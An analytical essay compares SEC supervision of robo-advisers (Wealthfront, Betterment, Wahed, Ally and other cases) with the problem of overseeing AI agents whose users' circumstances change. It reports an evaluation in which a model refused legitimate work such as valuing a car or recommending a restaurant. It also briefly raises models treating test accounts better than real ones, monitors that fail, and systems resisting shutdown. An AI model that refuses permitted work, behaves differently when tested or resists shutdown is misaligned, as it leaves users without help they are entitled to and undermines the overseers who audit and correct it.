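The objection about shareholders is also stronger for some business models than others. A provider funded by subscriptions can be loyal to users and still make money, but one funded by sellers' commissions would need another source of income, or at least users' informed consent to the commissions. A duty of loyalty is arguably meant to have this effect, though some users would lose a free service.

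### Testing whether models are loyal

Researchers first tested whether language models could recognize disloyalty. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) imagined an AI adviser that was told to maximize a client's wealth at retirement and took wild risks, since a high average return doesn't guarantee a comfortable old age. Because no list of instructions could rule out every such mistake, Nay proposed adding "serve as a fiduciary to me", so that the system could draw on everything courts have written about a fiduciary's duties.

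To test whether models understood the phrase, Nay started with more than 18,000 US court opinions that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty and narrowed them to about 500. A model converted each opinion into a series of situations, actions and verdicts. That model and others then predicted from each situation and action whether the court approved.

| OpenAI model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
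| curie (2020) | 27% |
| text-davinci-002 | 73% |
| text-davinci-003 (late 2022) | 78% |

Always giving the same verdict would have scored about 50%. The weakest model could do worse than that because it was also allowed to answer "unsure". The top score calls for some caution because text-davinci-003 had written the answer key itself and paralegals had not yet checked it. In the sample case Nay prints, several actions carry a negative verdict although the text describes them only as the plaintiffs' allegations. All of these models are long obsolete, and current ones would surely do much better, but an adviser that can recognize disloyalty may still be disloyal.

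Greenwood's evaluator, which a Stanford project on loyal agents commissioned, tests conduct instead. It gives a model a written contract with duties such as loyalty and disclosure, and a file of the user's limits, such as $200 per purchase. The model then responds to 40 consumer scenarios and 7 business ones, and a second model judges the answers. In April 2026 GPT-4o-mini, a small and already dated model, passed 33 of the consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones.

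All seven failures were refusals to do legitimate work. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the model replied that valuations were outside its authorization. It also declined to recommend a restaurant because its approved vendors were Apple and Amazon. It treated a limit on purchases as a limit on everything. An agent like this would avoid disloyalty only by refusing work it should do.

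Only three of the 47 scenarios counted as tests of a conflict of interest, and the model passed them all. Three passes are very weak evidence, because a model that failed 63% of the time would still pass three in a row about once in twenty attempts. In one of the three, a request for a television, the model passed without openly disclosing any affiliate relationship. In another scenario, not among the three, the model should have disclosed a 5% commission on project management software, but it declined to help with signing up and never mentioned the commission. The scoring program did not count this as a conflict test because the scenario's data lacked the necessary label, though an earlier version had recorded it as a pass.

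A more basic limitation is that Greenwood's system prompt told the model to be loyal, whereas the danger Riedl and Desai describe is a system prompt that tells it to favor a seller. A model that follows its system prompt would pass Greenwood's test, but it would also favor the seller over Denise if its prompt told it to.

Tests in simulated shops address the problem more directly. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues varied the prices, positions and labels of products in a mock online store and had models choose among them. The models tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to favor those the platform endorsed. Because the platform decides which products to endorse, it could steer the models through its labels without changing the system prompt, even though their avoidance of sponsored products may look like loyalty.

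An auditor could test loyalty more directly by giving an agent the same shopping task many times and changing only which seller pays a commission. A loyal agent's choices would not depend on the commission. Suppose an agent picks one of two similar sellers in 50% of runs when neither pays a commission, and in 58% when that seller pays one. The auditor would need roughly 600 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Denise could never do this with her own purchases, but an auditor could run the software that many times in an afternoon at little cost.

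The auditor would have to repeat the test, because commercial deals can change without any change to the model. An agent that served Denise faithfully at 30 could be selling to her at 35 under a contract her provider signed the month before. The auditor has to know about the contract to know when to test again, which is a good reason to make providers report such deals even if no user reads the reports.

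## How broken promises by automated advisers were found and punished

Regulated financial advisers must keep much of the evidence that an auditor would need, and the SEC can demand to see it. The SEC's published cases against robo-advisers, which go back to 2018, show which failures this kind of supervision catches and how long it takes to catch them.

### From registration to repayment

A robo-adviser that registers with the SEC files Form ADV, a public description of its services, fees and conflicts of interest. The SEC can compare this dated statement with what the firm does later. Sometimes the SEC can bring a case on the form alone. In June 2026 a federal court entered a default judgment against a purported adviser over misrepresentations in its form, according to the SEC's *AI Financial Education Foundation Ltd* (2026).

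A registered firm must also write policies for preventing violations, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer. In 2017 guidance reprinted by Morgan Lewis, SEC staff suggested that a robo-adviser's policies should cover its code. The firm might test code before using it and periodically afterward, check that it performs as clients have been led to expect, and tell clients about changes that could materially affect their portfolios. Morgan Lewis commented that routine maintenance might well be too minor to disclose, and that disclosure shouldn't get in the way of correcting code.

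An advisory firm has to keep copies of its written agreements with clients, any advertisement it sends to ten or more people, and the calculations behind any performance figure it advertises. Failing to keep these records is a violation even if nobody loses money. Sidley's *2025 Fiscal Year in Review* (2025) reports that one adviser paid $175,000 in December 2024 to settle charges that included missing performance records.

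SEC examiners can ask for all of this. An information request from September 2017, also in the Morgan Lewis collection, has more than 60 items. The examiners asked for details of changes to the code for rebalancing and tax-loss harvesting, a list of trading errors, clients' complaints, and the automated reports that compliance staff used to monitor the algorithms. They also asked whether the firm prompted clients to update their information and how it dealt with outdated account data. Four years later, they published the findings on outdated client profiles described earlier. But the SEC supervised more than 12,000 advisers in 2017, and some had gone years after registering without an examination.

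All the robo-adviser cases below ended in a settled order, in which the SEC publishes its findings and the firm accepts a penalty without admitting or denying them, so no court tested the evidence. The legal standard was also fairly low, because negligence was enough, as in the Schwab case. A penalty normally goes to the US Treasury, but the SEC can create a Fair Fund, from which the firm pays clients who were harmed.

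### Tax savings that clients did not get

The SEC brought its first enforcement actions against robo-advisers on December 21, 2018, including one against Wealthfront, which then managed over $11 billion. From October 2012 to May 2016, Wealthfront stated in a paper on its website that it monitored clients' accounts to avoid "any transactions that might trigger a wash sale". A wash sale happens when an investor sells something at a loss and buys the same or nearly the same thing within 30 days, which means she can't use the loss on that year's taxes. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), Wealthfront had not programmed its software to do this monitoring. The software could sell a fund at a loss and buy it back two weeks later while rebalancing.

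At least 31% of the accounts in the program had some wash sales, but these made up only about 2.3% of the losses harvested from 2014 to 2016. On average, $23 of every $1,000 in harvested losses would not count that year, which delays a saving of $3.45 at a 15% tax rate. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty, which was also for failing to properly disclose about $97,000 in payments to bloggers for referrals. The money went to the Treasury, and the SEC did not make the firm repay anyone. A firm that charges 0.25% a year on $11 billion takes in about $75,000 a day, so the penalty would equal little more than three days' fees.

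Until January 2016, Betterment's software generally scanned each account for losses to harvest on every trading day. Betterment then split its clients into two groups and scanned each group on alternate days. This was a reasonable engineering decision, because the volume of trades had become a constraint, but Betterment didn't analyze what it might cost clients and didn't tell them. Some of its marketing continued to describe daily scans until April 2019, and whenever the software harvested a loss, the client received an email describing the service as working "every day". About 25,000 clients lost some $1.9 million in potential tax benefits, an average of $76 each, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023).

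Two other problems affected fewer clients, but those clients lost more on average. From September 2017, clients could combine Betterment's own portfolio with one designed by an outside manager. Betterment restricted harvesting where the two overlapped, to avoid wash sales. This was a sensible precaution, but the firm did not disclose it until January 2019, and at least 3,200 accounts lost a total of about $1 million, or roughly $310 each. Two coding errors also disabled harvesting for about 760 accounts whose owners had turned it on. One error lasted more than two and a half years and the other nearly three. At least 700 of these accounts lost a total of about $1.1 million, or almost $1,600 each.

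Betterment found one of the coding errors after a client's question and the other after an inquiry from an outside adviser whose clients used the platform. When that adviser also asked why some accounts showed so little harvesting, Betterment credited the adviser's clients with about $9,000 but gave nothing to other clients with overlapping portfolios. It told clients affected by the longer error that they might have missed opportunities in 2018, although it knew the error had begun in 2016.

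From July 2017, Betterment's policy required its compliance officer to check whether changes to the software called for new disclosures. But until 2021 the firm lacked adequate procedures for engineers and compliance staff to keep each other informed, so the people who wrote the disclosures could easily miss a change in the code.

In April 2023 Betterment agreed to put $9 million into a Fair Fund. Clients receive what they lost, with interest if the fund allows, and anything left over goes to the Treasury. According to PLANADVISER, Betterment said the problem involved less than 1% of the losses it had harvested since 2014 and that it expected the median payment to be under $100.

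### Exaggerated returns and missing AI

The other case of December 2018 was against Hedgeable, a much smaller firm with $81 million under management. It advertised that its clients had earned 4.2% a year in 2014 and 2015, while clients of two rivals had lost 0.53% a year. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018), both figures were totals for the two years. Correcting this error alone would have reduced Hedgeable's advantage from 4.7 percentage points a year to 2.3.

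Hedgeable had also based its own figure on just 22 accounts in 2014 and 38 in 2015, leaving out 1,104 others. It counted only clients who stayed for a full calendar year, and these clients were likely to have better returns. It produced its rivals' figure by going through the account-opening process on their websites and estimating how their models would trade. It could not produce records to support either figure, and paid $80,000. Emperor Investments paid $25,000 in 2021 over misleading performance claims and undisclosed payments to bloggers, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC fines robo-adviser Emperor Investments for false disclosures* (2021).

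In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two firms that had claimed to use AI. One of them, Toronto-based Delphia, told clients from 2019 to 2023 that it fed their data into machine learning to predict which companies would do well. It had no such capability. According to Davis Polk's *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update* (2024), Delphia admitted during a 2021 examination that it had not used clients' data, but kept making the claim. O'Melveny's *SEC Targets “AI Washing” in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers* notes that a 2022 press release still described algorithms the firm had not developed. Delphia paid $225,000 in the settlement.

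Global Predictions, in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised tax-loss harvesting that it did not offer. It claimed $6 billion in assets under management on its website but reported zero in its annual filing, according to Financial Planning's *Beware, boasters*. Anyone who compared the two could have noticed the discrepancy. The firm paid $175,000.

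### Missing trades and self-interested ones

Wahed Invest runs portfolios that follow Islamic law. From September 2018 to July 2019, it told clients that it regularly rebalanced their accounts, but it did no rebalancing and had no policy on when to do any, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wahed Invest LLC* (2022). Its advertisements also promised "Zero Rebalancing Fees". Wahed announced two funds of its own that did not exist. When it later launched a real one, it moved more than $13 million of clients' money into it without first explaining its own financial interest.

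Wahed paid a $300,000 penalty in 2022 and had to hire an independent consultant, whose review covered its marketing. ThinkAdvisor's *Robo-Advisor's Pro Athlete Ads Violated Marketing Rule, SEC Says* (2024) reports that the SEC penalized Wahed another $250,000 in November 2024 for not disclosing details of athletes' endorsements and for running advertisements that showed back-tested returns. Many of those advertisements appeared after the 2022 order.

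In April 2019, SoFi Wealth similarly moved about 20,000 accounts out of other companies' funds and into two that its parent company sponsored, according to the SEC (2021). It paid $300,000. Bloomberg Law's *SoFi Sued by SEC Over Conflicts in Proprietary ETFs* (2021) adds that the firm did not properly take clients' taxes into account. The switch was worse for clients with large unrealized gains, who would owe tax on them, than for clients with losses.

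The most recent of these cases resembles Schwab's. Ally Invest offered an account with no advisory fee and kept 30% of it in cash. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026), it chose that percentage partly to make up for the missing fee, because an affiliated broker received some of the interest on the cash. Ally failed to tell clients this from September 2019 to August 2025, and for three of those years it recommended this account by default. It paid $500,000 in March 2026. Ally had left its disclosure uncorrected for three years after June 2022, when the SEC announced a $187 million settlement with Schwab, a much larger firm, over a very similar arrangement.

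### How long it took, and what it cost

The delays below run from the start of each problem to the SEC's order.

| Firm | Problem lasted | Order | Delay in years | Penalty | Client loss stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront | 2012–2016 | December 2018 | 6 | $250,000 | None |
| Hedgeable | 2016–2017 | December 2018 | 2 to 3 | $80,000 | None |
| Wahed | 2018–2019 | February 2022 | 3½ | $300,000 | None |
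| Betterment | 2015–2019 | April 2023 | 7½ | $9 million | About $4 million |
| Delphia | 2019–2023 | March 2024 | 4 to 5 | $225,000 | None |
| Global Predictions | 2023 | March 2024 | About 1 | $175,000 | None |
| Ally | 2019–2025 | March 2026 | 6½ | $500,000 | None |

In both tax cases, the firm had corrected its main statements years before the order, so the order came too late to protect anyone from the original problem and could at best repay clients and warn other firms. The shortest delay was for false claims on a public website, which an investigator can check without access to the firm's code.

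Only Betterment's order allows the penalty to be compared with the loss. The firm paid $9 million for about $4 million of harm. If the SEC catches fewer than 44% of such problems (4 divided by 9), firms on average pay less than their clients lose. Nobody knows the true share, but Betterment found its coding errors only because two people happened to ask, which suggests that some such errors are never found.

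### Why none of these cases concerns a changed client

In each case, the SEC compared what the firm had told clients with what it had done. An investigator can usually settle the matter with a dated copy of the statement and the firm's records. None of these firms paid a penalty because a client's portfolio no longer suited her circumstances. SoFi's switch came closest, because its effect depended on each client's tax position, but the charge was mainly about an undisclosed conflict of interest.

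Such cases may become even less likely under the current SEC leadership. Under Chair Paul Atkins, all but one of the Commission's cases alleging a breach of fiduciary duty have relied on the duty to disclose conflicts, according to Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty*. An outdated client profile would normally fall under the duty of care.

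One possible explanation is that the harm is hard to measure. If the firm leaves Denise's account at 80% in stocks after she loses her job, she has $16,000 more in stocks than she can afford. If stocks halve, the mistake costs her $8,000, but if they gain 20%, it earns her $3,200. American stocks rise in roughly three calendar years out of four, so the mistake would not lose most clients in her position any money, even though the firm exposed all of them to the same risk.

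That can't be the full explanation, because the SEC doesn't have to prove a loss. Stradley Ronon points out that the Ally order contains no finding of investor harm. The breach itself is probably harder to prove. The SEC could show that Wealthfront's statement was false by finding wash sales, but to show that a firm should have known about Denise's job, it would have to argue about what her withdrawals revealed and what a reasonable adviser would have asked.

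The SEC pursued Betterment over alternate-day scans that cost clients only $76 each on average, so a small loss per person does not rule out enforcement. An outdated profile can cost a client far more, about $660 a year in the example given earlier. But Betterment's case was practical because one change in the code affected thousands of people in the same way. To build a case about outdated profiles, a regulator would have to examine each client's history separately.

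The problem is probably not rare. Examiners reported in 2021 that some firms had no adequate policy for asking clients about changes in their circumstances. Ally, a medium-sized firm, has about 80,000 advisory clients. If one in ten has a major change each year, that is 8,000 people. Complaints may well be rare, because clients never see the portfolio they would have had. Some disputes also stay out of public view because many advisory contracts require private arbitration.

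The most convincing explanation is therefore that broken promises are hard to prove, and a specific promise would make proof easier. Suppose a firm's terms stated, "If your regular deposits stop for two months, we will ask you about your income within 30 days." An examiner could then search for every account where deposits stopped and check whether the firm sent a message. The FCA was able to count missed reviews in Britain for the same reason.

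But a firm that falls short of its promises can fix the mismatch by weakening the promises. In July 2018, while its website still described daily scans, Betterment added a contract term that disclaimed any guarantee of how often it would harvest losses. It didn't notify existing clients. Until 2023, its contract left them to check the website periodically for changes. Ally likewise ended its violation by updating its disclosure, and the SEC did not order it to hold less cash. A regulator that punishes only false statements gives cautious firms a reason to promise very little. To avoid this, it has to set some minimum promises itself, as Rule 3a-4 does with the yearly contact.

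### What an AI agent would have to record

The same checks would work for an AI agent only if its provider kept comparable records. The robo-adviser cases indicate what those should be.

| Record | The kind of problem it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Every version of the provider's promises and terms, with dates | Betterment's references to daily scans after it had stopped them |
| Each user's instructions and settings on any given date | Accounts in which an error had turned a service off |
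| Every action, and every check that led to no action | Wahed's missing rebalancing |
| Each change of model, system prompt or tools, with its expected effect on users | Betterment's untested move to alternate days |
| Users' questions and complaints, grouped by cause | An error that one client noticed and that affected 600 accounts |

Several of the worst failures were things the software failed to do. An examiner can't detect a skipped scan from a list of trades, because a scan that finds nothing also produces no trade. An agent's log should therefore include the checks it ran. If Denise's agent is supposed to compare insurance quotes every autumn, and it does so and keeps the old policy, the log should record both the comparison and the decision. Otherwise an examiner couldn't tell whether the agent chose to keep the policy or never compared quotes.

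The record of settings matters just as much. Betterment eventually had more than 275,000 accounts with tax-loss harvesting turned on, and one of its coding errors affected about 150 accounts. An examiner who picked 100 accounts at random from that total would have had only about a 5% chance of including any of the 150. But an examiner could have found all of them in minutes by comparing a list of accounts whose owners had turned the service on with a list of accounts the software had scanned. Betterment could not have supplied the first list for March 2016 to October 2017, because it had not kept accurate records of who had chosen the service.

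Examiners could find outdated instructions only if the log also recorded when the agent received news relevant to them. If a redundancy letter reached Denise's inbox on March 3 and the agent first asked about her budget on September 10, an examiner could see a six-month delay without estimating what it cost her. If the provider had promised to ask within a month, the broken promise would be as easy to prove as a wash sale.

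Storage should not be a serious obstacle for the basic log. Agents on Robinhood make nearly 30 million transactions a day. At 10 kilobytes each, a year of records would come to about 110 terabytes, which fits on about half a dozen large hard drives. Saving everything a model read before each decision would take far more space and create a detailed file on the user's private life. The provider might therefore let an examiner see the dates and types of events but require the user's permission or a court order to open the letters themselves.

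A language model's decision is harder to reconstruct than a rebalancing program's. An examiner can usually rerun the program with the old inputs and get the same trades. A language model may give a different answer the second time, and once its provider retires it, nobody outside the company may be able to run it. Providers could keep retired models available to examiners, but a few years might not be long enough, because the SEC took more than six years to reach an order in three of the seven cases in the table.

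### Could outside examiners help?

The SEC's settlement with Wahed set terms for the independent consultant. Wahed chose and paid the consultant, but SEC staff could object to the choice. The consultant had up to six months to review the firm's policies, with access to its files, records, staff and offices. Wahed had to adopt every recommendation within 60 days of receiving the report, and could not use legal privilege to keep information from the SEC. To protect the consultant's independence, the terms barred it from any other professional work for Wahed during the review and for two years afterward. The report would normally stay secret.

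AI companies have given outsiders access without such an order, but that access depends on the companies' agreement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of Anthropic's work and tested models for OpenAI. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, has also worked with OpenAI.

Both evaluators have published findings, whereas the consultant's report on Wahed would normally stay secret. But Wahed had to act on the consultant's findings under an order that the SEC could enforce. An evaluator that needs a company's agreement for access is in a weaker position if the company dislikes the findings, and may worry that the company will allow less access next time.

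The evaluators also look for different things. METR mainly studies what advanced models can do and whether they might escape human control. Denise could not learn from that work whether her agent still pays for a service she cancelled. Many of the relevant promises come from the company that offers the agent rather than the one that trained the model, so an evaluator of Anthropic's models might not see how Robinhood describes its overnight Loops, or whether they run as described.

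An examiner could test how the finished product treats people whose lives change, which the SEC has not done in any of these cases. The examiner could open accounts for invented users, give each agent standing instructions, and let a few months pass. Then some of the users would receive a redundancy letter or mention a divorce, and the examiner would record whether the agent asked about the old instructions or kept following them. The test itself requires no estimate of financial loss and no access to real people's data. If 60 such accounts all pass, the failure rate for cases like these is probably below 5%. The main risk is that the provider or the model recognizes the test accounts and treats them better than real ones, so the examiner should compare the results with the logs of actual users.

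## Does the comparison hold for general AI agents?

Tests with invented users would show whether an agent keeps up with changes in a person's life. An examiner also needs a standard to test against, and the standards discussed so far come from finance. The case for borrowing them runs as follows:

1. Robo-advisers and AI agents both act for long periods for people whose circumstances and wishes change.
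2. Financial rules dealt tolerably well with this problem for robo-advisers.
3. Whatever made those rules work is already present for AI agents, or someone can build it.
4. Therefore, similar rules should govern AI agents.

### Do AI agents have the same problem yet?

Nobody has kept an AI agent for a decade, so the claim about long periods is a forecast. It could be wrong if people switch to a better agent every year or two and answer new questions each time, because their instructions would never get very old.

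But an agent can end up with an outdated instruction much sooner than a robo-adviser because it follows many more instructions. Suppose each standing instruction has a 5% chance of going out of date in any year, independently of the others. If a robo-adviser follows one instruction, the client's choice of portfolio, there is a 5% chance that it is out of date after a year. For an agent with 40 instructions, the chance that at least one is out of date is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. Users who switch agents will probably transfer their old instructions, since few people would want to enter 40 of them again.

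### How well did the financial rules work?

Financial rules kept clients' money in their own names, let them leave, and gave the SEC grounds to punish false statements. They did much less about outdated client profiles, and the SEC did not punish a firm for one in any of the cases described earlier, so "tolerably well" is a generous description in that respect.

Gamba and colleagues offer a partial explanation. MiFID II made the criteria for assessing a client's risk public. Firms met the requirements formally but still decided details such as how to word the questionnaire and which funds to offer by default. These details matter a good deal. In one study they cite, investors who had previously held only stocks stayed at a platform's default of 50%, and first-time users were the least likely to change it. In another, the explanations that firms added to meet European transparency rules sometimes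 made clients trust a recommendation more without understanding it better.

The SEC's cases suggest that rules work best when they require something an outsider can date and count. The record supports giving AI agents duties that can be checked this way, but it gives little reason to expect much from a general duty to keep an agent's actions suitable.

### What changes when an agent can do almost anything

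A robo-adviser might choose among ten model portfolios, so an examiner could read every recommendation it can make. An agent with 30 kinds of action can produce about 24 million different sequences of five actions (30^5), so no table of suitable actions could cover them all.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say what the agent may sell, to whom, or by what methods. Agency law has long dealt with vague instructions like this. Under the Restatement, an agent must interpret the principal's words reasonably, infer what she wants done, and sometimes ask her to clarify. These rules don't depend on a menu of approved products, so they fit an AI agent better than suitability rules do. But compliance is harder to check, because people can disagree about what was reasonable.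 Firm limits on spending and on kinds of action are therefore more important for an AI agent than for a robo-adviser.

Trades are also easier to reverse than most of what an agent might do. If a robo-adviser wrongly sells Denise's stock fund, she can buy it back the next day, perhaps at a worse price and with a tax bill, but she can't easily take back a resignation letter. Suppose her agent takes ten actions a day, makes a mistake in one of every 500, and can't undo 2% of its actions. It will make about seven mistakes a year, and about once every seven years it will make one it can't undo. If it asks her before every irreversible action, she will get one question every five days, which seems a small burden for catching most of the irreversible mistakes.

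An AI agent also sees far more of its user's life than a robo-adviser does, so a wrong inference can do more damage. If a robo-adviser wrongly concludes that Denise has divorced, the mistake affects one account. An agent could change her insurance, emergency contact and investments in one afternoon. The agent should confirm a major fact with her before acting on it in several parts of her life.

The difference between fixed code and a language model matters less than it seems to, because readable code made robo-advisers easier to supervise but the rules never depended on it. Developers can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, though Kolt notes that this text may not reflect how the model really decided. Regulators can't directly inspect a human adviser's reasoning either. Since 1940, they have supervised human advisers under financial law by examining what the advisers recorded,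 what they told clients and who paid them. An AI agent can keep far more complete records than a person would.

### Kolt's objection to the usual remedies

Kolt accepts much of the comparison between human and AI agents. Both may know more than the principal, exceed their authority, serve someone else, or hand work to others. But Kolt argues that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) work less well on AI agents.

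Paying a human agent for good results works because people want money, and an AI agent has no such desire by default. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that giving a program its own financial interests would create the conflicts that agency law is meant to prevent. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence rather than bad motives. For example, an AI customer service agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar case gains nothing from the error.

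Agents are difficult to monitor because they can act too fast and too often for people to follow. Many of their decisions, such as how to run an online shop, are hard to judge even afterward. Companies could use other AI systems as monitors, but these can fail in the same ways, and people who trust a monitor may check less themselves.

To enforce a human agent's duties, a principal can dismiss the agent and courts can impose penalties. Misconduct can also ruin the agent's reputation. Fines and reputational damage do not deter software. Shutting it down may be difficult if important work depends on it, and harder still if the system can resist.

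The robo-adviser cases are a partial answer to this objection. The SEC fined Wealthfront, which had revenue and a reputation to protect, and never tried to deter its software. Penalties on firms also covered incompetence, including the coding errors that caused some of the largest losses per client at Betterment. Kolt's points about incentives and penalties are good reasons not to treat the AI agent itself as the wrongdoer, but they don't count against imposing duties on the company behind it. Monitoring remains a serious problem, because a company can't correct mistakes it doesn't know about.

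Kolt proposes three principles for AI agents: visibility, liability and inclusivity. For visibility, Kolt discusses real-time tracking, logs, better access for auditors to the underlying models, and markers that show when an AI agent is involved in an activity.

Kolt warns against applying agency law mechanically to decide liability. A principal is generally less liable for an agent she controls less, so a company might escape liability by giving its agent more freedom. Kolt would consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Under the Restatement, a principal is also liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a similar rule for the companies that design and deploy AI agents. That liability covers only foreseeable harm, which Kolt thinks may be too narrow for systems that behave unpredictably. Harm from outdated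 instructions is foreseeable, however, because any company can expect some of its users to lose their jobs or divorce.

Inclusivity means that an agent should consider people other than its user. Kolt asks whose interests an agent should serve, including what to do when a user's interests change, but leaves these questions open. The robo-adviser record is least useful here because Denise's index funds have almost no effect on her neighbors.

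### Which company owes the duty?

A robo-adviser's client deals with one licensed firm, but Denise's AI agent might run on one company's model, inside another's app, and trade through a third's brokerage. The law firm ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) starts from the idea that a duty should fall on whoever can control the risk. Developers control a model's core behavior, while deployers control its permissions, goals, monitoring and updates. Users can give or refuse consent, but they rarely see the system's real incentives.

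By this test, the deployer should be responsible for keeping Denise's instructions current, because it stores her profile and decides when the agent contacts her. The developer might share responsibility if it sold a model for this work that could not recognize an obvious change. ZwillGen considers expanding product liability so that a defect could include a design that foreseeably leads to disloyal results. But it acknowledges that product law is better at preventing injuries than disloyal results, since a product can be safe and work exactly as intended while serving someone else's interests.

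Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that courts could impose fiduciary duties on deployers now, without a new statute. The duty would depend on how the deployer markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. The system's own words could help create the duty. If an agent tells Denise "I'll look after your finances," and she relies on that, its deployer would owe her loyalty, care and confidentiality within the scope of what the agent took on. The deployer could not remove those duties through its terms of service.

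Under this approach, the broker that hosts an agent and describes its advice as a friend's would have to defend the whole product, not just its contract. The approach also suits long relationships, because the deployer's duties grow as the agent takes on more, such as when an agent that began by booking flights now pays the mortgage.

The weakness is that nobody knows the answer until a court rules. Companies could also train their agents to keep reminding users that the agents are only tools, much as robo-advisers weakened promises they couldn't keep. Marks looks at how users actually rely on an agent, which would limit this tactic, but Denise would have to sue to benefit. A statute that assigned the duty in advance would be quicker and fairer to both sides.

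### Can one person supervise 10,000 accounts?

ZwillGen describes a "supervision paradox" in which a human adviser nominally supervises 10,000 accounts that an AI system manages. The adviser cannot realistically exercise judgment over any single decision, so the human supervision meant to protect the client is a legal fiction.

If the system takes three actions a day in each of 10,000 accounts, the adviser has 30,000 to review, which leaves less than a second for each in an eight-hour day. Random checks wouldn't help much. If one action in 1,000 is seriously wrong, the system makes 30 serious mistakes a day, and an adviser who checks 50 actions at random will come across one about every 20 working days.

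Robo-advisers have operated at this scale for years without anyone reviewing each trade. Their staff can test a rebalancing rule once and expect it to behave the same way in every account, but a language model may behave differently from one account to the next. ZwillGen's objection is therefore stronger against AI agents than it would have been against Betterment.

People can't supervise an agent's transactions one at a time, but they could review most of the life changes that make a client's instructions go out of date, provided that software finds those changes for them. Such changes are rare. If one client in ten has a major change each year, 10,000 clients produce 1,000 changes, or four per working day, and one adviser could spend two hours on each. Even if three out of four alerts were false, there would be 16 a day, and the adviser could spend half an hour on each.

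### Who can challenge the rules?

Gamba and colleagues compare technologies partly by whether outsiders could challenge the decisions that shaped them. They find that the SEC's rulemaking on fiduciary duties kept open the question of whose interests an adviser must serve. The SEC has to consider public comments on a proposed rule, courts can review the result, and a later Commission can revise it. With spam filtering, by contrast, inboxes became much cleaner as large email providers took over, but people lost the public forums where they could dispute a filter's criteria.

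An open process doesn't guarantee that clients win. Industry opposition helped defeat the SEC's 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in advisers' technology. But in June 2026 seven House Democrats, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), cited the proposal's public file when they asked the SEC to return to the issues it had raised.

Companies are now settling similar questions for AI agents in technical standards. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, specifies how agents connect to outside services, including what counts as a tool that an agent may use and what data it may exchange. Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anyone can propose a change to the protocol, but a board of companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI controls the foundation's budget and membership rules. User groups have no formal standing and no way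 to contest a decision that harms users.

The choice of fields in a technical standard could matter a great deal to Denise. If a standard has no field for the date she last confirmed a permission, a bank that receives a request from her agent can't tell whether she confirmed it last week or ten years ago.

Gamba and colleagues conclude that aligning individual agents is not enough, because better training can't change what the standard permits. They recommend that outsiders be able to audit agents' actions, that users be able to run their own software instead of depending on a provider, and that user representatives have a formal right to challenge decisions. Auditing conflicts with privacy, since a personal agent's log is close to a diary. The case for giving representatives that formal right seems stronger, because it takes few resources and is easier to grant while the standard is new.

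### Where regulators stand in late 2026

SEC chair Paul Atkins set out the agency's general position in May 2026 in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He said that firms are responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy and for telling investors how they use them, and that the SEC will not dictate which models firms use. He also rejected the idea that AI requires an entirely new regulatory regime.

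Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division that oversees investment advisers, said in January that models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). He was talking about how advisers vote clients' shares, so the remark may not extend to trading. In February he said that liability concerns were slowing the use of AI but "should not be insurmountable", as Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) reports. In the same speech he acknowledged unresolved questions about whether some AI tools give investment advice or have to register, and who is responsible for their errors, according to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026).

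Daly has since told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) reports that examiners have begun asking how firms train and supervise staff who use AI.

All this deals fairly well with a firm that deploys its own agent, but the letter from Foster and Sherman concerns customers who connect someone else's agent to a brokerage account. Miczulski points out in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* that the letter came less than a month after Robinhood first offered this. Platforms disclose that they do not supervise, monitor or audit these agents, and warn that the agents may act on outdated information. Foster and Sherman ask the SEC 13 questions, including whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties,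 when a developer must register as an adviser, whether the SEC requires limits on funding and order size, and whether agents trained on similar data might all trade the same way at once. None of the questions covers what an agent should do when the customer's own circumstances change.

The lawmakers wanted answers by July 31, but the blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) had found no public reply by August 13. The post also points out a gap in the SEC's principle. If a broker provides the account, a developer provides the agent and the customer connects them, it is unclear which of them has "deployed" the tool. Senator Warner (2026) had complained to the Treasury on June 2 that unclear rules for AI agents put financial firms and their customers at risk.

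FINRA applies its existing rules to brokers whatever technology they use. It has suggested that firms log what their agents do, restrict what the agents can access, and decide where a person must stay involved, but these suggestions cover only the firms' own systems.

ESMA took a similar position in a May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services. It said that a firm's management is responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them, and that the firm must still act in its clients' best interests. The statement covers firms' own use of AI and came two years before Scalable Capital let customers connect outside assistants.

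The FCA has said it does not plan special rules for AI. It relies on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and on rules that make named senior managers accountable. In January 2026 it opened a review of how AI could change retail finance, including through agents that act for consumers.

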